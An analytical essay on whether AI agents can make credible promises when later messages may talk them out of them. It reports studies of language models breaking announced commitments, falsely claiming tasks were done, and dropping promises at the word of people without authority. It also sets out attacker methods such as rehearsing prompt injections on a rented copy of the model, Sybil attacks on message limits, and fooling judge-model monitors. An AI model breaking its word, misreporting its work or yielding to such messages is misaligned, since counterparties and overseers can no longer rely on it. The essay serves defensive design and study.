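# Credible commitment by AI agents and resistance to persuasion

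## Promises, threats and what makes them believable

A commitment is a restriction that someone accepts now on what they will do later. A borrower commits to repay a loan, a builder to finish a house, a state to defend an ally. The commitment is credible if the other party has good reason to expect it to be kept. Economists and political scientists have studied credible commitment by people, firms and governments since at least the 1950s. The question of credibility now also arises for AI agents, which are software systems, mostly built on large language models, that negotiate, trade and run errands for a person or a firm, and make promises in the process. An AI agent chooses its actions based on what it has read, and it keeps reading after it makes a promise, so a later message may lead it to break that promise.

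### What a commitment is

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a standard definition in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. An actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that going back on it becomes impossible or would leave it worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. Belief is a slightly weak test for someone about to hand over money, who needs good reason to believe, because people believe false things. But a commitment achieves nothing if nobody believes it, so *Conditional Recall* (2025) ties the value of a commitment to whether the parties expect its maker to honour it.

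A promise is a commitment to do something that benefits the other side, and a threat is a commitment to do something that harms it. Both can be hard to believe because the maker would often rather not follow through when the time comes. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) gave the example of a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents of wages. The union doesn't want to strike, even after the employer refuses. It gains only if the employer believes the threat and gives in, in which case there is no strike. Someone who would fight back anyway if attacked needs no commitment, because he is only describing what he already has an incentive to do. Promises are more of a burden than threats because the maker of a successful promise still has to deliver.

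Schelling held that a promise is necessary whenever an agreement leaves one side an incentive to cheat. His example is a legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. It is a liability once a lawsuit arrives, but without it a company could not borrow money or sign a contract. He also noted that the person who receives a promise can release the promiser from it, whereas a threat would be worthless if its target could cancel it.

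*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer science definition of a promise, in which a debtor owes a creditor some action once a condition holds, within a time window, unless a release cancels the debt. The paper studies promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, a chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow may have no scheduler and may not run again until the user writes. When four small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their own runtime, they made such promises, or falsely reported the job as done, in 45.9% of cases. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, was 4.4%, but that model also judged the replies. Promises of this kind are not credible even if nobody tries to talk the agent out of them, but the harder case is an agent that can do what it promised and might not.

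### A trade that fails

Suppose a firm needs a large data set cleaned, and the cleaned data are worth 10 to it. An AI agent offers to do the work for 6, payable in advance. The work would cost the agent 3, for computing time, for instance. The agent's gains and costs belong to whoever it acts for. The firm is the counterparty, the one who must decide whether to rely on the agent. There are three possible outcomes.

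| | Counterparty's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| The counterparty does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| It pays and the agent does the work | 10 − 6 = 4 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| It pays and the agent does nothing | −6 | 6 |

Game theorists solve such a problem by starting with the last decision. Once the money has arrived, the agent gets 3 if it does the work and 6 if it does nothing, so it does nothing. The counterparty can see in advance that it would lose 6 by paying, so it keeps its money. Neither gains anything, though a completed trade would have left the counterparty 4 better off and the agent 3 better off. Both sides understand the situation and have all the information they need. The trade fails only because the agent is free to take the money without doing the work, and the agent is worse off for having that freedom.

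If the agent faced a penalty above 3 for taking the money and doing nothing, doing the work would be its better choice and the trade could go ahead. The counterparty can have reason to pay even if it is not certain that the agent will do the work. If it thinks the probability is *q*, paying gives it 10*q* − 6 on average, which is positive when *q* is above 0.6. A promise is therefore credible in this trade if it gives the counterparty good reason to put *q* above that level.

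Simply saying "I will do the work" does not supply that reason, because an agent that intends to cheat can say it just as easily. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk: they cost nothing and bind nobody. People get around the problem with courts, with reputations, or by cutting the deal into pieces. Schelling recommended the last of these. With ten payments of 0.6, each against a tenth of the work, the counterparty never has more than 0.6 at risk. (The temptation returns at the final instalment, and strict reasoning from the end then unravels the earlier ones too, so the method relies on some value in continued trust.)

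Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, doubt that reputation will be of much use with AI agents, because operators can start them up and shut them down at will. They built a board game in which two language-model players need each other's coloured chips to cross the board. In one version, each player can agree to pay for the other's later moves, but these agreements are not binding, and a player may fail to pay when the time comes. The researchers then added contracts that the players negotiate beforehand and that a program or a judge model enforces during play. They report that such contracts can improve joint results more than ordinary trading does. Because the enforcement comes from outside the agents, this result is little evidence of whether an agent's own promises can be trusted.

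Language models often fail to do what they announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in one-shot games with a public announcement before each private move. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers had assigned the announcements, and a model may be less inclined to follow an announcement it didn't write. In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote their own announcements over ten rounds of play. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the lowest individual effort sets everyone's reward. Llama 4 Maverick broke its word 98.6% of the time in a game about going to a bar that is only fun when fewer than half the players turn up. Each model's rate varied enormously from game to game.

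A high rate of broken announcements does not always mean cheating in the ordinary sense. When five copies of Llama shared a restaurant bill, they kept announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheaper one, which benefited them all. But a counterparty cannot predict what an agent will do from its announcement or the name of its model. Some of the models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding, so mixed groups had persistent winners and losers.

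### The advantage of tied hands

Schelling's essay is famous for showing that having fewer options can be better when other people respond to the options one has. He put it as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

His main illustration is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000. If he says this is his limit, the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000 and presumably would. So the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He shows the seller the bet. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale, and he takes it unless he would turn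 down a profitable deal out of spite.

The forfeit had to be at least $4,000, because with a smaller one the buyer would still have accepted some price above $16,000. It is just as important that the buyer cannot revoke the bet and that the seller can see it. A secret bet would only have taken away the buyer's flexibility, and a bet that the third party will cancel for a fee is a weaker commitment than it appears.

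Schelling pointed out that using a representative can make a commitment credible, just as a bet can. If a board of directors has authorised its buyer to spend at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the buyer cannot offer more, and a seller who knows this gains nothing by pressing for it. Much of the interest in AI agents as negotiators comes from this observation.

The buyer limits his own options to get a larger share of a fixed gain. In the data-cleaning trade, limiting one's options creates the gain. An agent that could visibly give up the option of keeping the money without doing the work would earn 3 instead of 0, and the counterparty would earn 4.

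### Why developers may build agents that can commit

Researchers in cooperative AI, a field that studies how AI systems and people can do better together, have treated commitment as a core ability from the start. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out the field's programme, lists commitment alongside understanding, communication and institutions. It defines a commitment problem as the inability to make credible threats or promises, and cites political science work arguing that rational parties fail to cooperate only because they lack information or cannot commit. Better communication can help when parties lack information, but not when they cannot commit.

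Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other's best reply is to cooperate, so both do. An unconditional commitment to cooperate would not help, because the other player would exploit it by defecting. The data-cleaning agent also needs a conditional commitment, to work if and only if the payment arrives.

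Dafoe and colleagues think conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind whoever makes them to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Software could help, since a program can store a long list of conditions and act on them without anyone's further consent. Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish "soft" commitment devices, which change the payoff from an action, from "hard" ones, which remove the option of taking it.

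Hammond and colleagues expect that the benefits of credible commitment will give people an incentive to build AI systems capable of it. For example, an AI system could commit to erasing private information after using it, which a person can't do because people can't forget on demand. They also warn that the ability can be used for bad purposes as readily as good ones. Ransomware, for instance, is more profitable if the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's files on payment.

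### What is different about an AI agent

The house buyer's $5,000 bet is a contract with someone else, so it stays in force whatever the seller says. An AI agent's promise usually has no comparable outside stake behind it.

An AI agent can be described as a policy, a rule that takes everything the agent has read so far and returns a probability for each action it could take next. This history, *h*, includes the agent's instructions, the messages it has received, the results of its searches and its own earlier words. If the agent promises to clean a dataset in exchange for payment, the promise becomes part of *h*, and the probability that the agent does the work is π(work | *h*). If a message *m* arrives after the payment and tries to talk the agent out of its promise, the probability becomes π(work | *h*, *m*). The policy receives both the promise and the later message as text, and the probability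 depends on both.

This creates a second way for a promise to fail, separate from the temptation in the table. The agent may have had no plan to cheat, and given the history it had when it promised, it might have done the work 95 times in 100. A counterparty that tested it on such histories would have found it reliable. Then a new message changes the input, and the same policy returns a different answer. An outside penalty helps only in part, because it affects the agent's choice only through what the agent has read and concluded about it, and a message can influence those conclusions too.

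Several parties may send such a message. The counterparty can write again after paying, to change the order or cancel it. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, saves 3 if the agent skips the work, and may be able to instruct the agent or even replace the model behind it. The message may also come from an outsider, meaning anyone else whose text reaches the agent, such as a colleague in a shared channel, a rival firm, the author of a web page the agent looks up, or an attacker who has planted instructions on that page.

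*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of text that arrives after a promise. In a simulated company chat, an AI agent promises a colleague to do a chore, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. The promise is worded identically in every run, and only the messages around it vary. When nobody cancelled the request, Qwen3.8-27B left the promise unfulfilled in 31% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17%, for reasons such as forgetting or stopping to ask for missing details. When a co-worker with no authority over the request told the agent directly to drop it, the figures were 89% and 83%.

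Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, and in the same experiment a paragraph of company policy about who may cancel a request made both models far more careful. Such training and instructions change how likely an agent is to keep its promise, but the promise remains in the same stream of text as everything that comes after it. The chores also had no payoff for the agent, and the co-worker offered it no argument or bribe.

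## The argument that reliance requires resistance to later messages

In the data-cleaning trade the firm pays first and then waits for the work, and while it waits the agent goes on reading. These facts support an argument that the firm should pay only if nothing the agent might read in the meantime would talk it out of doing the work:

1. A counterparty relies on a promise only if it has good reason to think that performance is likely enough.
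2. Once the counterparty has relied, someone gains if the agent does not perform, and that person can send the agent messages.
3. What the agent does depends on the messages it receives.
4. If a reachable message would make the agent default, someone who gains from default will look for that message and send it.
5. Therefore the promise is credible only if no reachable message would make the agent default.

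An agent defaults if it doesn't do what it promised. A message is reachable if someone can think of it and get it to the agent. The conclusion is stronger than the premises support, and every premise has exceptions, but a weaker version of the conclusion is defensible and still demanding.

### How small chances add up

The firm needs the probability of performance to be at least 0.6. Suppose the agent is hard to persuade, so that each hostile message has only a 1 in 200 chance of making it default, independent of the other messages. The agent does the work only if it withstands every message, so the probability of performance after *n* messages is 0.995 to the power *n*.

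| Hostile messages | Probability of performance | Firm's average gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 3.95 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 3.28 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.37 | −2.33 |
| 482 | 0.09 | −5.11 |

The 102nd message takes the probability below 0.6, and from there on the firm would have done better to keep its money. (482 is the number of attempts it took in the Freysa contest, in which members of the public paid to try to talk an AI agent into giving up a prize fund.)

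A success rate of 1 in 200 is realistic for prompt injection, a related kind of attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read, such as a web page. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in one benchmark succeeded in 0.5% of cases with one attempt and in 5.5% within 15 attempts. For the newer Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% and 2.0%. For Muse Spark, the best model from any other company, attacks succeeded in 16.5% of cases within 15 attempts. These figures measure how often a model obeyed a planted instruction. Messages could make a model break a promise more or less often.

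The same figures show that attempts are not independent. If they were, a 0.5% success rate per attempt would give 7.2% within 15 attempts, but the benchmark found 5.5%. The gap widens with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Independence would give 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

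One likely reason is that the agent is much easier to persuade in some situations than in others. An agent that gives in to 9.4% of attempts in half of all situations, and to none in the other half, also has an average of 4.7%. An attacker with a hundred attempts will nearly always succeed in the first half and never in the second, or about half the time overall. The power formula is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast across many situations. But if the firm can't tell which kind of situation it is in, the probability that the agent will perform is, as far as the firm knows, 0.5, which is still below what it needs.

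Testing the agent on ordinary messages does not show the firm how reliably it will perform against a hostile sender, who chooses which message to send. Suppose the firm tested 1,000 ordinary messages and only five made the agent default. A sender who already knows one of the five will send it first. The firm measured the average of π(work | *h*, *m*) over the messages *m* in its test, but a well-informed sender can reduce that probability to its minimum over the messages he can reach. A sender who has to search by trial and error gets closer to that minimum the more tries he has. So if only one message can get through, the firm does better with an agent that performs 90% of the time whatever it reads than with one that performs 99.9% of the time but has a single trigger that everyone knows.

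### Whether the counterparty needs performance at all

The threshold of 0.6 comes from what the firm stands to gain and lose. If it gains *G* when the agent performs and loses *L* when the agent defaults, it should pay when *q* is at least *L*/(*L* + *G*), here 6/(6 + 4). The firm needs a more resistant agent when its margin is thinner. At a price of 9, *q* would have to be at least 0.9, and an agent persuaded by 1 message in 200 could receive at most 21 messages before its *q* fell below that.

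Anything that reduces *L* lowers the threshold. Suppose the agent's principal leaves a deposit *D* with a third party, who gives it to the firm if the agent defaults. The firm then loses only 6 − *D*, and the threshold becomes (6 − *D*)/(10 − *D*). A deposit of 3 lowers the threshold to about 0.43, and a deposit of 6 lowers it to zero, so the firm can pay without any opinion about the agent. Escrow, where a third party holds the price until the work is done, has the same effect. The first premise is therefore false as it stands, because a counterparty needs either performance or adequate compensation, and the compensation doesn't have to depend on the agent being steadfast.

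Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, take this approach because they think instructions, policies and agreements are only text, which cannot make an agent comply. In their design, the parties write their agreement as precise conditions that a machine can check. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the money and any sensitive documents. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the conditions. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

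In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or better, and may send the passport only to the consulate. It then reads an email telling it to send the passport to another address, and tries to. The Airlock blocks this because the address is not on the approved list, so it doesn't have to recognise the email as an attack. The agency collects 300 euros from escrow once the agent proves that it has booked the rooms and that the consulate has granted the visa. If that doesn't happen within 30 days, the family gets the 300 euros back.

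Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold for every agent, including a malicious or hijacked one, if certain assumptions about the Airlock and its tools are true. The proof does not guarantee that the family gets its trip. An agent that a message has turned against the family cannot leak the passport, but it can still stay idle for 30 days, leaving the family with its escrow money but no holiday. Escrow would likewise turn the firm's loss of 6 in the data-cleaning trade into a loss of time, which may or may not be small.

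Someone also has to decide whether the agent has done the work. A program can check that a cleaned data set has no duplicate rows, but it can't easily check that the agent fixed misspelled names correctly. For conditions that need judgement, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. They acknowledge that the way people present evidence can influence such an expert. A hotel could write its description to win a rating it does not deserve. The travel contract records the first rating so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one, but this does not stop a misleading description from influencing that first rating.

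The same difficulty arises with proposals to reverse a bad deal afterwards. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests that two people could agree that a trade between their agents is void if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, meaning that it used a cleverly written message to make the other ignore its rules. The third party could be an automatic monitor. But if the monitor is a language model that reads the conversation, the message that fooled the agent may also fool the monitor.

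Designers can build an enforcer that reads almost nothing. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post written at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers simple automatic mechanisms whose workings anyone can check from outside, but such mechanisms probably cannot represent most of the contracts people would want. Chan and colleagues find a similar limit in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that move money when a condition holds. An agreement about the state of a building, for example, needs a reliable digital source of facts about the building, and often there isn't one. An enforcer that has to judge more also has to read more, which creates more chances to mislead it.

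Courts do read and judge, and parties spend a great deal of money trying to persuade them. Courts are protected by hearing the other side, taking their time and allowing appeals, but those protections are slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends naming arbitrators and cancellation periods for high-value agreements, so that a party can contest an exploited deal, "though only at human speed". Contracts also leave things out and cost money to enforce, as *Conditional Recall* points out, and the firm will not sue over a loss of 6 if the lawsuit costs 10. The law generally does not treat the agent as a person who can answer for a breach, though it may hold the people or companies behind it liable.

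External enforcement is the best answer to the argument that reliance requires resistance to later messages. If a deposit covers the firm's loss and a simple check shows whether the agent did what it promised, the firm does not need the agent to resist persuasion. In other cases, whoever holds the money or decides the dispute must resist persuasion instead.

### Who gains from default

In the data-cleaning trade, the principal gains if the agent skips the work, and a competitor of the firm may also gain if the firm misses a deadline because it lacks clean data. Conflicts of interest are easy to find when one company hires an agent that another company runs. For example, Ciliberto and colleagues' travel agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, even though the hotel has no ratings.

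The timing matters as much as the motive. If a message changes the agent's mind before the firm has paid, and the agent says so, it does little damage because the firm can keep its 6 and look for someone else. After payment, a warning no longer protects the firm. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation between AI agents, counts a public commitment as broken when the agent's final action violates it "without public warning, retraction, or renegotiation". The partner need not have formally accepted the commitment, as long as it was specific enough to rely on.

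Often nobody gains when an agent breaks a promise, such as a promise to book a meeting room. The agent may still read something that makes it default, as in the office-chat experiment by Wei and colleagues, where a co-worker with nothing to gain told it to drop the chore. For accidental messages like this, the relevant measure is the average rate of default, and ordinary testing will give a fair idea of it. The worst case becomes relevant when someone is searching for a message that will make the agent default.

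The firm can also shrink the principal's gain by paying in instalments. With ten instalments, the principal saves only 0.3 by skipping the next tenth of the work. But an outsider who wants the whole project to fail may gain as much as before, since he only needs to stop the agent once at a critical stage.

### How far the agent's conduct depends on messages

For most useful work, the agent cannot be isolated from later messages once the firm has paid. To clean the firm's data, for example, the agent has to read them, and some of the cells will contain text that other people wrote. Whether the firm can rely on the agent therefore depends on whether what it reads can affect this particular act in this setting.

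The answer varies widely even for a single model. VentureBeat reports, from the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6, that an attack on the model in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6%. Additional safeguards reduced the last figure to 57.1%, which would still leave the firm below its threshold.

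The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the newer model did better, with no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to the system card. This is the best evidence that premise 3 could fail for some acts, because an agent could read hostile text without changing what it does. But by the usual statistical rule for samples with no events, zero in 129 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. If each message succeeded at that rate, the firm's chance of the agent resisting 22 messages would be below 0.6. OpenAI had said the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The tests also cover only planted instructions, and an agent that ignores those might still accept a good argument or a false report.

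#### Reputation

An agent's dependence on messages would matter less if the agent could see for itself that keeping its word earns it more. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability δ of another one like it, and that a single default ends the relationship. An agent that always does the work earns 3 per trade, for an average total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that takes the money and does nothing earns 6 once. Doing the work earns more if δ is above one half.

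This deters an agent that has the right value of δ, but a message can give it the wrong one. Either "This client is closing down next week" or "your principal has already refunded them" would do so if the agent believed it. Wei and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a colleague claimed that the promised action had become impossible. The agent had a tool for checking the claim, which GPT-6.1 Sol used in 65% of runs, Qwen3.8-27B in 56%, and the other four models in at most 35%. Reputation also doesn't deter an outsider, who doesn't care how the agent is regarded.

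Reputation also has weaknesses unrelated to persuasion. It requires accurate monitoring and patient players (*Conditional Recall*), as well as a persistent identity (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*). And honesty in small matters may be weak evidence of honesty in large ones. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that if the stakes start low and rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest early on, whatever they mean to do later. One commenter on the post replied that this problem partly corrects itself, because if small-scale honesty proves little, fewer agents will bother to fake it, and it will then prove more. That seems right, but it concerns only what an agent intends. An agent with good intentions and a clean record can still receive a message that no one has sent it before, and its record may not show how it will respond.

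#### Persuadable people

People are persuadable too, and other people lend them money every day. If persuadability ruled out credible promises, there would be no human commerce.

Part of the explanation is that law and reputation hold people to their promises, and a borrower knows about both without being told in the same conversation as the lie. Another part is that people are hard to experiment on. After 50 requests to release a payment, a clerk will have become suspicious, warned a colleague and perhaps called the police. An AI agent may start each conversation with no memory of the last one, so it is in the same state at the fiftieth attempt as at the first. A fraudster also can't practise on an exact copy of the clerk, but he may be able to rent the model behind an agent and practise on it repeatedly.

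These differences depend at least partly on design. A developer could give an agent a memory of earlier attempts and a way to block a sender. People also fall for fraud, which is why firms require two signatures on large payments. The human case counts against requiring an agent to resist every message, but it is much less reassuring to someone relying on an agent that has no memory, runs in thousands of copies and has access to the money.

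### Whether the search pays

The fourth premise assumes that a hostile sender will find it worthwhile to search for a message that works. Suppose default is worth *V* to him, and each message costs him *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. Another message is worth sending as long as *pV* is greater than *c*. If *V* is 3 and *p* is 0.005, he should keep sending messages until one succeeds, provided each costs him less than 0.015, and he will need 200 on average.

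Whether it is worth searching for a message that would break the agent's promise depends on the size of the trade. If one unit is 1,000 dollars, the prize is 3,000 dollars and each message is worth up to 15 dollars of effort. Few people would write 200 careful messages by hand for that, though a program could produce them for much less. If one unit is a dollar, each message has to cost less than 1.5 cents, and the risk of getting caught may be enough to deter the sender. So an agent can make a credible promise even though some reachable message would break it, because nobody will find it worthwhile to look for that message. This is probably true of much everyday trade.

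This protection is weaker if many firms hire agents that run on the same model. A message that works on one agent may work on the others, so the sender stands to gain the combined value of all their defaults. A sender with access to the same model can also weaken the protection by testing messages in private and sending the target only the one that worked. Both methods can fail, because agents built on the same model may have different instructions and tools.

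Rehearsal also undermines the defence of limiting how many messages the agent will accept. If each message has a 1 in 200 chance of success, a limit of 101 messages keeps the probability that the agent performs above 0.6. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2% the limit could be 255, and at Opus 4.5's rate of 4.7% it would have to be 10. All three limits assume that attempts are independent, so on average they err on the strict side. A limit on each sender fails if one person can pose as many, which Chan and colleagues discuss as a Sybil attack. A limit on the total number of messages is harder to get around, but it makes the agent less useful and doesn't help if the first message to arrive is the one that worked in rehearsal.

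### The claim that survives

The original conclusion required that no reachable message should make the agent default. This asks too much, because the firm can live with a 40% chance of default, because compensation can replace performance, and because a message that exists may cost too much to find. What remains is a conditional claim:

*Suppose that the counterparty's protection depends on what the agent later chooses to do, and that someone who can reach the agent would gain more from default than it would cost to find a message that brings it about. Then the counterparty has good reason to rely on the agent only if the agent would probably still perform after receiving the messages such a person could find and deliver. How probable this must be depends on what the counterparty stands to gain and lose.*

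Requiring an agent to resist later messages differs from requiring it to be well-behaved because it concerns the messages a hostile person would choose. Resistance can also be a matter of degree. Bounded persuadability is a guaranteed limit on how much a stated set of messages can change the probability that the agent will keep its commitment, and it can be formally defined in several ways.

The claim is strongest for large, slow transactions where the quality of the work is hard to check, especially if the agent reads text from many strangers. It barely applies to a small purchase with the money in escrow.

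### Resistance without performance

A counterparty who knows that an agent resists persuasion still doesn't know that it will perform, because it may default without any encouragement. In the announcement games of Shi and colleagues, models often departed from their announcements even though nobody sent them a hostile message. A judge model reviewed the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures and found that most of it did not mention breaking a promise. The models had apparently just picked the move with the better payoff, which greater resistance to persuasion would not prevent.

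The agent may also have promised something it has no means of doing. Tang and colleagues measured this in their October 2026 study of empty commitments. They wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise about the future, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". Other requests asked the model to watch for an event, arrange a call back, send something later or remember a fact for next time. They gave each request to four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups. The setups varied in whether the model received a short statement of what it could do between messages, and whether it acted as a general assistant or as a support agent for a utility company. The study collected 23,440 responses in total.

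Besides empty promises and false reports of work done, a response counted as a failure if the agent had a suitable tool and made the promise without using it. For the general assistant with no statement about its situation, the failure rates were:

| What the agent had | Share of responses that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| A clock, a calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler and reminders | 14.8% |
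| The same basic tools, plus memory across sessions | 28.8% |
| The same basic tools, plus a way to pass work to human staff | 23.7% |

Of the 45.9%, 37.2 percentage points were empty promises and 8.7 were false reports such as "Reminder set". The rate ranged from 35.5% for the best of the four models to 59.7% for the worst.

The headline figure depends on the mix of requests. Just over half of the 293 requests came from templates that the researchers wrote, and without tools these failed about twice as often as real voice-assistant commands (51.7% against 26.2%, for both roles together). The automatic checker also flagged some replies that human annotators accepted. Even after discounting the failures to account for this, the rate without tools is at least 31.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, whose failure rate without tools was about a tenth as high, usually declined or explained how users could do the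 task themselves. So better models may mostly no longer have this fault, while the cheaper ones that many businesses run still do.

Tang and colleagues tried three remedies on the open-weight models. Telling the model what it could not do between messages cut the failure rate without tools to 25.0%, but made no difference when a scheduler was available. Strict orders never to promise an unscheduled action lowered the rate without tools by 40.6 percentage points. With a scheduler, the same orders increased refusals of reminders that the models could have set by 8.8 points. Having the model rewrite replies that the checker flagged lowered the failure rate by 42.5 points without tools and 12.5 with a scheduler, with few additional needless refusals. The rewriting turned bad promises into honest refusals. In the data-cleaning trade, an honest refusal leaves the firm with 0 instead of −6, but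 the data still does not get cleaned.

The counterparty therefore has to estimate three probabilities: that the agent can do what it promised (*a*), that an agent able to do it would do so if it received no hostile messages (*b*), and that the agent withstands *n* hostile messages. On the simple model used above, *q* is the product *ab*(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *a* at 0.95, *b* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.005, *q* stays above the firm's threshold of 0.6 for up to 70 hostile messages, compared with 101 if *a* and *b* were both 1. If a chatbot without a scheduler promises a reminder for tomorrow, *a* and *q* are both zero, even if no message could persuade it to break the promise.

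## Which messages may release an agent from its promise

An agent's resistance to messages it reads after making a promise is worth having only if the agent still responds to the ones that ought to stop it. If an agent ignored everything it read after the firm had paid, no hostile message could stop it from cleaning the data. But it would also carry on if the firm wrote to say that it no longer needed the data, or if the file turned out to contain stolen medical records.

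Later messages that bear on a promise fall into five kinds:

| Kind of message | Example in the data-cleaning trade | What a reliable agent does |
|---|---|---|
| A release by the party owed | The firm writes that it no longer needs the data | Stops |
| A claim that performance is impossible or harmful | Someone reports that the file is corrupted, or that it holds stolen records | Checks the claim, and stops only if it is true and serious enough |
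| A reinterpretation of the promise | Someone argues that "cleaned" only means that the file opens without errors | Keeps to what both sides understood at the time, and asks the firm if that is unclear |
| An appeal to adopt different goals | Someone argues that the computing time would do more good elsewhere | Does the work |
| A cancellation by someone without standing | A rival of the firm, or the agent's own principal, tells it to drop the job | Does the work, and asks the firm if in doubt |

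### Whose word ends a promise

The firm can end the promise without giving a reason, whereas a stranger can't end it however good his reasons are. The philosopher David Owens (2006) offers an explanation in *A simple theory of promising*. Many philosophers hold that people make promises to give each other reliable information about what they will do. Owens thinks promises exist because people also have an "authority interest", meaning that they often want the right to decide what somebody else does. If a driver promises a friend a lift home, the friend gains the right to require the lift or let the driver off.

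Owens supports this by comparing promises with predictions. Suppose a man tells the organiser of a protest march that he hasn't finally decided but will probably come, and that she can sensibly keep him a seat on the coach. He owes her an honest and reasonable forecast, and a warning if he changes his mind. If he had promised to come, a warning would not be enough. Yet the forecast may be as reliable as a promise, so the wish for reliable information doesn't explain why only the promise obliges him to turn up. Likewise, an agent that has promised to clean the data can't release itself by telling the firm in good time that it has reconsidered.

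This theory explains who may cancel a promise better than it explains why anyone would want one. According to a review of Owens's 2012 book, *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, the authority interest is an interest in having a breach count as a wrong, which is different from wanting the promise kept. The firm wants clean data, so it needs a reason to expect that the work will be done, as well as the right to demand it.

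Wei and colleagues, who ran the office-chat experiment, take from Owens the idea that a promisee has the power to release the promisor. They treat this power as part of a wider standing to make claims on another person, an idea from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who holds that a promise gives its recipient the authority to demand performance. They use "standing" to mean a particular speaker's entitlement to release a particular promise, regardless of rank. A manager may outrank the employee who asked for a room but have no standing to release the agent from its promise to book it. A junior colleague has that standing if the employee named her to decide.

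Computer scientists had already built release into their models of software agents. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) writes a commitment as C(*x*, *y*, *G*, *p*), meaning that the debtor *x* is committed to the creditor *y* to bring about the condition *p*. *G* is the "context group", the community whose rules apply and which settles disputes. In the data-cleaning trade, *x* is the agent, *y* is the firm, *p* is that the data are clean, and *G* might be the online marketplace where they met.

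On Singh's account, a commitment can end early if the debtor cancels it, subject to the group's rules on cancelling, or if the creditor or the group releases the debtor. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* sets out a later version of the scheme, in which a release terminates the commitment but a cancellation may leave it violated. So an agent that writes "this job is cancelled" after the firm has paid is in breach, whereas the same message from the firm releases the agent.

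Singh thought irrevocable commitments were too inflexible for most purposes, and that the terms for revoking a commitment matter as much as the terms for satisfying it. An earlier version of his notation gave each commitment a clause stating when the debtor could cancel. If the clause is always false, the commitment is irrevocable, and if it is always true, the debtor can cancel at will. Most interesting cases lie in between, such as a clause that lets the agent cancel only if the firm has cancelled its own commitment to supply the file.

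Wei and colleagues give standing to the creditor, to anyone the creditor has named to decide on the promise, and to anyone the operator's policy allows to release it. Including the operator's policy makes sense inside a company, where one employer sets the rules for everybody. Between strangers it creates a loophole, because the operator may be the principal who saves 3 if the agent stops. The firm should therefore accept only release rules that it could see when it paid.

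Even a genuine power of release can be a weak point if the wrong person holds it. In Schelling's house sale, the third party who took the buyer's bet holds it. The seller could get the third party to cancel the bet cheaply by threatening to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much. The data-cleaning firm is less exposed to this risk because it holds the power of release itself.

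### How well models track standing

In an office-chat experiment published in October 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether language models follow these rules. The assistant promises the requester that it will do a chore, then reads the messages that follow. When it receives an automated notice that it is time to do the chore, the researchers record whether it does it.

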